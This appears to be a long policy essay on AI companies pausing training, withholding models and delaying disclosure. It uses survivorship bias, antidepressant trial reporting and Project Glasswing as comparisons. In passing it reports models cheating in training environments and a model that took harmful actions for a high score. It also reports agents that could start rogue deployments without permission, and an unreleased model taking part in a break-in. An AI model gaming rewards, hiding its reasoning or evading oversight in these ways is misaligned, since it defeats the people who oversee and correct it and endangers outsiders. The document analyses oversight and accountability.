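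By spring, Anthropic was creating new environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its real thinking. In April it therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments because models could cheat in them or because the tasks were broken or badly set up. It reinstated these only after fixing them.

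Anthropic's month-long freeze applied to changes to the environments, and the company did not say whether training runs continued in the meantime. The disruption to its work is easier to see in the broader security effort it began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

A three-day rollback is a small correction, and developers presumably also return to earlier snapshots for routine technical reasons. But the flaws behind the rollback and the freeze could matter a good deal. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model in 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score, while the company's ordinary models misbehaved less. Other developers use similar training methods and could have learned from Anthropic's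 experience months earlier.

### A delay before training began

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay was due to concern about safety and security, but was not prompted by an incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause, by contrast, had all followed something going wrong.

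This delay is also the hardest of these decisions to assess, because there is no partial run that somebody could examine. Only the company knows when the run would otherwise have started, and preparations for a large run can slip for ordinary reasons. It is unclear whether this was the delay that Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned to Mills six days earlier.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow the cycle of using each model to help build the next, and does not slow the training of the model that triggers the wait.

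In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but argues that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. A company can therefore delay a particular run while opposing a pause across the field, and its announcements are easy to misread if people use "pause" for both.

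### How long the public waited

The table gives the disclosure lag for each decision and for the Astra finding that led to one of them. It includes restarts because people who hear only that training stopped will assume it is still stopped.

| Decision or finding | When it happened (2026) | When the public learned of it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rolls back three days of Mythos Preview's training | February | 31 August | Six to seven months |
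| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April | 31 August | Four to five months |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Late July | 18 August | About three weeks |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | Around the start of August | 31 August | About a month |
| OpenAI finds that Astra may be Critical | 6 August | 7 August | One day |
| OpenAI restarts its large run | 28 August | 1 September | Four days |
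| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 20–25 September | 25 September | Five days at most |
| OpenAI resumes that work | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | By late November | 30 November | Unclear |

Several of these dates are approximate because the companies gave only a month or a rough duration, but the lags differ by more than this imprecision could explain. The two longest lags followed the February and April events, which involved nobody outside Anthropic. No customer or other business had noticed them, and Anthropic described them only when it was explaining the summer's incidents. The shortest lag followed a finding under a written policy, which gave OpenAI a definite event to announce.

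### Ad hoc decisions that outsiders cannot check

Neither company gave enough detail in August for an outsider to work out how much it had slowed down. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures for either, and it did not name the models in the two-week pause. Anthropic did not name its models or say how many environments it had paused. Neither said how much computing power the paused work normally used, or how the chips were used in the meantime. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it restarted its largest run but did not say how much would be enough.

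Neither company named an outsider who had confirmed that training stopped. Anthropic planned for METR to independently review the incidents, but not the pause. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October, Reuters reported. Their review gave outsiders some independent evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but none about whether or when its training runs had stopped.

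Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. This last criticism soon looked well founded, because OpenAI's September incident came less than three weeks later and the company acknowledged that it had exposed a gap in its controls.

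OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it. Anthropic says pacing across the field should be "legible and verifiable", but it does not set that standard for its own internal decisions, where it says it puts safety ahead of speed case by case. The distinction is convenient for Anthropic because every pause so far has been internal and so falls outside the standard.

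Both companies have at least become more predictable. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to apply to every model that advances the frontier, even if nothing has gone wrong. Compliance with the wait is harder to check, because Anthropic presumably decides which models advance the frontier.

Its most useful answer to Adler may be the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei describes, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this arrangement on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. With access to the company's computing records, they could establish which runs had stopped and when they restarted. The public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.

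## Why a safety record of released models alone misleads

Developers rarely publish system cards for models they decide not to release. So anyone studying how often training produces a dangerous model, or how good developers are at catching one, has to rely mainly on models that passed their developer's checks.

Selection bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases chosen by a filter that is related to what one is trying to measure. If a developer tossed a coin to decide which models to release, the released models would be a fair sample of all the models it trained. Survivorship bias is selection bias in which only the cases that passed the filter are visible.

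An outsider wants to know what share of all trained models are dangerous, but can observe only the share among released models. The two shares are equal only if developers are as likely to release a dangerous model as a safe one, which safety tests are meant to prevent. If those tests were perfect, the public record would contain no dangerous models, whether the developer had trained one or fifty.

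### Wald's missing planes

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a statistics group at Columbia University that advised the US military during the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to put armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there have not come back.

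Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's wartime memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), are technical and give the military no advice. But W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same group, later confirmed the core of the story. He wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald assumed enemy fire struck all parts of a plane evenly. If so, the parts with few holes on returning planes were probably those where hits brought a plane down.

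Most of the memoranda deal with a related problem, how likely a plane is to survive a given number of hits. Casselman works through an example in which 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and eight have between three and five. The damaged planes carry 102 hits in all, none of which brought a plane down. Someone who looked only at the returning planes could conclude that enemy fire was harmless.

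Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes. In the simplest version of the calculation, a plane also has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. Each plane that came back with two hits then stands for 1/q² planes that would have taken two hits if none had gone down early. Adding up all such planes must give the 20% of the fleet that did not come home untouched:

0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

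The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. On these assumptions, the first hit brought down about 12 of the 20 lost planes.

Wald could do this only because he knew that 400 planes had taken off. Without that number, the same 380 planes would fit any value of q, from harmless hits to hits that were nearly always fatal. Similarly, people who study AI models from outside can count the models a developer has released, but they usually don't know how many it trained.

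### Twenty models, five of them withheld

Suppose a developer trains 20 models and gives each the same safety test. It withholds the five that fail and releases the other 15, one of which later proves seriously unsafe. The public record shows a serious problem in 1 of 15 models (7%), while the full record shows that 6 of 20 (30%) either failed the test or proved unsafe after release.

The true share of dangerous models could be different again, because a model can fail a safety test without being dangerous. Suppose researchers later examine the five withheld models and find that only three were dangerous. In that case, four of the developer's 20 models were dangerous, or 20%. The safety test caught three of the four and raised two false alarms.

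| Question | Released models only | All 20 models | All 20, after a study of the withheld five |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common are serious problems? | 1 in 15 (7%) | 6 in 20 failed the test or proved unsafe (30%) | 4 in 20 were dangerous (20%) |
| How often did the test stop a release? | Unknown | 5 times in 20 | 5 times in 20 |
| How many dangerous models did it catch? | Unknown | Unknown | 3 of 4 |
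| How many of its alarms were false? | Unknown | Unknown | 2 of 5 |

Outsiders cannot know about the false alarms unless someone studies the withheld models and publishes the findings. The developer may not know either, since it has little commercial reason to pay for more tests on a model it has shelved.

The figure of 1 in 15 is correct as the share of models on sale that have serious problems, and a customer choosing a product may not need to know anything else. But it is misleading as a way to judge the developer's tests or to estimate how often training goes wrong.

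The released models also make the test look worse than it is, because observers can see its one miss but not its three successes.

### Hidden danger and hidden restraint

A record of released models cannot show whether a safety framework ever changes what a developer does. Whether the framework has stopped five releases or none, outsiders see only system cards concluding that each released model was acceptable. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion, so that case does not settle whether a framework can change a developer's decisions. OpenAI's slowdown of work on Astra is better evidence that one can, but outsiders have that evidence only because OpenAI announced the finding that led to the slowdown.

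Records that cover only released models also hide how fast hazards are appearing. Suppose that one of the first ten models in the example failed the test, and four of the last ten. The failure rate has risen from 10% to 40%, but the public sees only that releases fell from nine to six, and could easily attribute the drop to a slower product schedule. If the first model with some dangerous ability is withheld, the public will also think the ability emerged later than it did, with the first released model that has it.

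The record can hide restraint as well as danger. If a second developer trains 15 models, tests none of them and releases them all, and one proves seriously unsafe, its public record is identical to that of the first developer, which held back five models. The careful company gets no credit, and a critic who claims that AI companies never hold anything back for safety sees no evidence to the contrary.

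Someone who knows only about released models will underestimate both how often dangerous models arise and how often developers withhold them. These errors do not cancel out, because the first makes regulation look less necessary than it is and the second makes the companies look less responsible than they are.

### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Nobody can yet measure how large this bias is for AI, because outsiders have no full list of trained models to compare with the published ones. Medical researchers have had something close to such a list. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, state its methods in advance, and hand over the raw data.

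Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked what doctors could read in journals against the FDA's reviews. For each of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, they looked for a matching article and, if they found one, compared its main result with the FDA's verdict.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the result as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
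|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% according to the FDA. The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The researchers measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations so that they could combine trials with different scales. They got 0.41 from the articles and 0.31 from the FDA's data, though every drug still beat the placebo when they pooled its trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the 74 and found a similar pattern, with 98% of positive trials published but only 48% of the others.

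Two separate problems produced the gap between 51% and 94%. Of the 51 trials with an article, the FDA considered 37 positive, so missing articles alone would have raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. The 11 articles that presented disappointing trials as successes raised it further, to 94%. Nine of those articles omitted the result that the researchers had originally declared most important.

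A complete list of AI models would solve only the first problem, because developers would still decide what to write about each one. In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and argues that a company's account of itself is incomplete even when nobody is lying, because an employee decides where it stops.

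The remark comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that every leading AI company should admit embedded evaluators. According to Ball, Anthropic's contract lets its evaluators publish findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic would then have less say over what is disclosed, at least on the subjects the evaluators decide to examine.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether drug companies had failed to submit articles on the antidepressant trials or journals had rejected them, so their study does not prove that the companies hid bad results. The safety record of AI models can also be badly distorted without anyone intending it, because developers usually write a system card when they launch a model.

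### What registration before the result adds

Researchers who register a trial before they have results state publicly that it exists and which outcome will count as success. Anyone can later check whether the results are overdue and whether the published article emphasizes a different outcome. A report written only afterwards allows neither check, however honest it is, because readers cannot know which other trials or outcomes the researchers left out.

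The rules in medicine reflect this. As *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains, US law requires those responsible for certain trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date.

There is some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

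Registration probably lowered the success rate by keeping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the one they had declared. Without registration, they could have presented that outcome as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

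But registration began for all of these trials at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials had compared new drugs with tougher alternatives, and found that about 60% used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave new treatments less room to help. The funding institute had also become more involved in running the trials. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

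Comparisons between registered and unregistered trials give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable main results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, though only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference in trials of new cancer drugs, possibly because companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

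Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved since trial registration became normal. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much.

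Large gaps remained for one drug, vilazodone. Journals published both of its positive trials but none of its five negative ones. The researchers' list gives no registry number for those five, so someone searching the public registry presumably would not have known they existed.

Together, these findings are good evidence that a selective record can mislead experts for years, and weaker evidence that registration fixes the problem. The case for registration rests as much on logic as on statistics, because people can't notice a missing result unless they know there was something to report.

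### Reporting duties that companies ignore

Registration lets people count missing results, but companies and universities still have to supply them. A European law in force since 2022 requires them to post the results of most drug trials within 12 months of the trial's end. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes the first study of how well they comply. Of the first 234 trials whose results were due, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had not fully reported.

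According to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*, the registry had more than 99% of the expected registration data, so the researchers could count the missing results precisely.

Twenty health groups, led by Health Action International (2026), broke down the 98 failures in a letter to the European Medicines Agency. Forty-seven trials had no scientific results document. Another 47 had a document that lacked the number of participants, the data on the main outcomes, or both, and four lacked only a summary for lay readers. Some documents did not make clear whether any patients had taken part. Bruckner, who led the study, concluded that regulators had never looked inside the files.

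The European Medicines Agency replied in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) that it shared responsibility for checking quality with the member states and the European Commission. It also listed improvements, including email reminders and better tracking. Bruckner (2026) noted in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that by November, results were missing for less than 10% of the trials due, by the agency's own count.

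Part of that improvement may be real, but the two counts probably measure different things. If every uploaded document had been accepted unread, only 47 of the 234 trials, or 20%, would have been counted as lacking scientific results. Regulators still do not appear to check whether the documents contain what the law requires.

American compliance is also patchy, years after reporting became mandatory. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency had not said which years the 29.6% figure covers. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent formal noncompliance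 letters to two companies in October.

If AI developers had to report every model they withheld, some would probably file reports with very little in them. But regulators would have an easier job than medical regulators do. The European registry holds more than 8,400 relevant trials, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a small team could read everything they filed.

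### How far the comparison with medicine holds

The antidepressant data also have a survivorship problem, because all 12 drugs won approval. Antidepressants that companies tested and abandoned are the closest medical equivalent of withheld models, but their trials are not in the sample. The study is therefore better evidence about selective reporting on drugs that reached the market than about abandoned ones. The nearest AI parallel to that selective reporting is a system card that omits an unfavorable test result for a released model.

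Medicine also does not require results from every experiment. The US reporting requirement exempts Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies in the American registry are not subject to the requirement. Anyone who cites medicine as a precedent for reporting every experimental model is therefore asking more of AI developers than the law requires of drug companies.

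Another difference is that models are few and unlike one another. Researchers can combine 74 antidepressant trials because all of them tested whether a drug relieved depression better than a placebo. AI developers use different tests, change them often, and apply them to models with different abilities. Even if developers hid nothing and the 20 models in the example were as alike as patients in a trial, 5 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%, because the sample is so small.

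Turner and colleagues argued that companies owe the public a good reason for not publishing a trial, out of fairness to the people who took risks to participate. That argument does not apply to a model that only its developer has used, because no patients enrolled to test it. A withheld model can still endanger people outside the company, but that is a separate reason for disclosure that would hold even if the public record were representative.

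The most important difference is that a trial has a result, whereas companies may withhold a model for commercial reasons even if it hasn't failed a safety test. In the example, all five withheld models had failed one. If three of them had instead been withheld because they were too expensive, counting them as safety problems would make the full record more misleading than the public one. A list of withheld models is useful for judging safety only if it gives the reasons and outsiders can check them.

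The medical figures therefore do not apply to AI. Journals overstated the effectiveness of antidepressants by a third, but this is no reason to expect the record of released AI models to understate danger by the same amount. The basic argument about selection still applies, because it depends only on the filter. However many models are released, their record cannot show how often a test stops a release or how often the test is wrong.

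Because there are so few models, outsiders are likely to learn more from detailed accounts of single cases than from failure rates. One well-documented case is enough to show that a safety framework has stopped a release, or that a test has raised a false alarm.

Declaring the test in advance would help even with a single model. If OpenAI had announced what score would let it restart its largest training run in August, outsiders could later have compared that score with the result.

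## Arguments for telling the public: internal risk, warning time and accountability

Gaps in the safety record matter most to people who study AI models, but decisions to withhold models also affect the public. There are three arguments for telling the public about these decisions. A withheld model may put people at risk, news of it may give them time to prepare for similar models, and they can't tell whether a company keeps its safety promises unless they know what it has withheld.

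### A model can be dangerous before anyone can buy it

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI can cause harm before it is released. Thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could misuse the model, and it could act against its developer's wishes, even during training. Tests just before release do little to prevent this if the company has already been using the model for months. Testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR instead compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before anything leaves the building.

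The case for public disclosure also requires accepting that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, that people have a claim to know about risks others impose on them, and that a confidential report to a regulator does not satisfy that claim.

The best objection to the claim about harm concerns theft. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, mostly share METR's worries, but they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one on public sale, and possibly harder. That is fair, but the argument only requires the risk to be substantial, not greater than after release. A thief who takes a withheld model also gets something that nobody can buy. Theft is only one of the dangers. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training systems and security controls,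 and that staff may use versions without the usual safeguards.

There is now some direct evidence about what internal models could do on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop, but it expected that to change substantially within months. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that internal models can endanger outsiders.

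Whether the public has a right to know is more debatable. People live with many risks that nobody tells them about, and the chance that a particular withheld model will harm any one person is tiny. But the possible harms are large, and a company that builds such a model in secret exposes people to them without their consent. METR makes a fairly limited request, which is that developers say what they are doing about the risk and let independent experts scrutinise it. It accepts that secrecy gives some protection against theft, and that a developer need not announce every ability at once. The right would hardly apply to a model no more dangerous than those already on sale, since the public already knows about that level of risk.

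One objection to public disclosure is that telling a regulator could be enough. Diners rely on food inspectors without reading the inspection files, and a regulator can order a company to change something, which a newspaper reader cannot. Some details should also stay confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend that only regulators see a company's safeguards against its own employees, because a malicious insider could use a public description to get around them.

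But diners know that the restaurant exists. If a regulator knows about a dangerous model and the public does not, the public cannot ask why the regulator allowed it. National regulators also answer only to their own citizens, but a stolen model could harm people anywhere, and officials in California cannot consent to that risk on behalf of people in Brazil. These are good reasons to tell the public that a dangerous model exists, roughly what the danger is and how the company is managing it, but not to publish the details that Delaney and colleagues would keep for regulators.

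### Warning of what other developers will soon have

If one company can build a model with a dangerous ability, others will probably do so soon. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. Disclosure would give defenders a head start if the prediction is right, if they can do something useful in the time, and if they need a public announcement to do it.

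Anthropic has an interest in seeming both ahead of its rivals and more responsible than they are, which is a reason to be a little wary of its forecast. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, wondered in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) whether the launch was mainly marketing. But within five months of Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI had judged its own model Astra to be at the Critical level for hacking. That is only one rival, and the period Anthropic named has just begun. Still, the general expectation that a lead will be short looks sound, and it fits what happened with GPT-2.

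Whether defenders can use the time is a harder question. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat it as a race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped. At each step, the chance of success depends on how good an AI model that side has. Once an attack works, the damage in each round is

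d × (1 − c)

where d is the damage if nobody has the patch and c is the share of users who have installed it. The share c is zero until the patch ships and then grows at a steady rate.

The attacker's route is shorter, so giving both sides a better model at once does not help the defender and can make things worse. Withholding the model from both leaves each with the previous generation. Defenders get a head start only if they receive the model first. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of the models' abilities from a panel of language models, so their numbers deserve less weight than their reasoning. On that reasoning, the outcome depends on who has the model, so an announcement that gave nobody access would not affect it.

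### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave defenders Mythos Preview first, is the best available test. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

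As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products do not appear in the public figures. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the open-source search on 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
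|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through each stage in turn, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without the same independent check.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower figure from Garrity's analysis, with 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Garrity counted the entries labelled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Maintainers have therefore fixed 4% or 12% of the reported flaws, depending on the count.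 Both shares are low, but Anthropic added more than half of the ledger's entries after early September, so some maintainers may have had little time to fix them.

Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled is less convincing. The number of entries labelled "fixed" rose by only 15 between September and November, but Anthropic's wider count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity also took a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), most of the ledger's duplicates are repeats of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's September post provides better evidence of rediscovery, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

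The complaint about overworked maintainers has more support. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Some maintainers have agreed to receive unchecked reports, which moves the work of checking onto them. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. It had rejected 19 because they were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Warning time helps defenders much less if they learn of flaws faster than they can repair them.

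Glasswing's large corporate partners seem to have done better with their own software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large US organisations in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the partners disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm per month, more than doubling their disclosures, and vendors took no longer to fix them. The share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

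This last result shows that attackers made little use of the additional flaws, which is reassuring. It does not show that attacks became rarer, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk also notes that Anthropic chose the partners, that Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and that published records do not show whether users installed the patches.

### How much the announcement itself contributed

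Mosk's data suggest that access to the model accounted for most of the measurable benefit. The partners' disclosures nearly doubled in March, when some of them already had Mythos Preview but the public had not heard of it. Chinese firms could read the April announcement but showed no comparable increase.

Disclosures by other firms outside China also rose. The announcement may have contributed, but little of the rise can be confidently credited to it. The rise was largest after 2 June, when Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name and which presumably include some of these firms. Independent researchers who had been searching the partners' code also moved on to other companies' software.

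Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to check their code with models already on the market. This is plausible, though the company was promoting a product for that purpose in the same post. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) provides independent evidence that officials took the model seriously. It describes a meeting at which the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urged bank chiefs to take precautions. According to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), the meeting took place on the Tuesday that Anthropic announced the model. Officials therefore probably knew about it in advance, so a private briefing might have achieved the same thing.

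The announcement could reach far more people than the programme. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced defensive tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company has since widened access and merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals into three tiers. Everyone outside these programmes has had to rely on the news and whatever models they could buy to prepare.

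How much an announcement helps by itself depends on the danger. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce photographs of anything. People who know it exists can be more suspicious of images, which takes almost no effort and requires no access to the model. An announcement alone does less to protect software, because repairing it takes tools and skilled staff. Only a few people can do much to prepare for biological weapons, so Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that news of a model that can help make them must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately.

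The warning argument therefore best supports telling the people who can act on the warning, and giving them access to the model where that is safe. It also supports telling everyone when many people can easily protect themselves, or when the developer doesn't know who needs the warning. Attackers and competitors will hear a public warning too, which is a reason to think about what it contains.

### Promises that outsiders can check

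Several developers promise in their safety frameworks not to release models they cannot make safe enough. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures build trust partly by creating a record that outsiders can use to check a company's later claims and behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company applies its rules consistently if they don't know which models it has held back.

Disclosing withheld models can help outsiders check whether a company is keeping its safety promises. Anybody can examine a model once it is released, but frameworks such as OpenAI's also require safeguards during development, and a company could ignore those without releasing anything. Disclosure also shows which risks a company considers too great for release. Anthropic explained in April why it was withholding Mythos Preview, so when it released Fable 5 in June, people could ask what had changed. They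 would not have known to ask if the company had kept the earlier model secret.

Companies' record on released models gives some reason to want such checks. Transformer reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had committed to publish reports on significant new models, although some argued that the commitment set no deadline. Critics could notice the missing documents only because the models were on sale.

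The objection that a developer writes the record itself is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to internal systems cannot verify much of what a company reports. They think companies still have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a false statement against them, but this deters a company only if the truth is likely to be discovered.

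An independent evaluator helps, but METR's 2026 assessment shows how much control companies can still have over a voluntary process. Any participant could leave silently before it had approved the use of its information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details about itself. Readers therefore cannot know whether any companies besides the four in the report began the process. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR disclosed all of this, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

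A developer that cannot yet safely reveal its reasons for withholding a model could first publish a hash of them, as Anthropic does in its ledger of software flaws before it reveals a flaw. A hash is a short code computed from the full text. Once the developer publishes its reasons, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. This would not show that the reasons were true or that the developer had recorded every case.

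### Would disclosure do more harm than good?

Public disclosure of a dangerous model reaches hospital security teams, legislators, insurers and others whom the developer might not have thought to warn, although most people can do nothing useful with the news. People's claim to know about a risk also doesn't depend entirely on whether they can use the information. A doctor should normally tell a patient about a serious illness even if there is no treatment. Most people's inability to act is a bigger problem for the argument about warning time, because the purpose of a warning is to help people prepare.

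Frequent alarms could also make people pay less attention. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and KIberblick notes that since late October curl has accepted reports of less serious flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. In Garrity's September data, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The comparison with public disclosure is loose, because maintainers are asked to do work and most readers of a disclosure are not, but it does suggest that developers should save urgent announcements for unusual dangers and describe other withheld models in routine reports, as Anthropic did with Model 2. They should also include evidence, since Garrity first became suspicious because so little of it came with the launch of Glasswing.

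A third worry is that the public might panic or politicians might overreact. When the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Even if Anthropic was right, officials were reacting to a finding they had received privately about a model already on sale. Confidentiality does not prevent overreaction, and it makes the decision harder for outsiders to criticise. After the public announcement of Mythos Preview, by contrast, the reported response was a meeting about precautions. Two cases do not show how politicians will react next time, but companies that would have to obey new rules are poor judges of whether a political response is excessive.

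### A model that nobody will ever use

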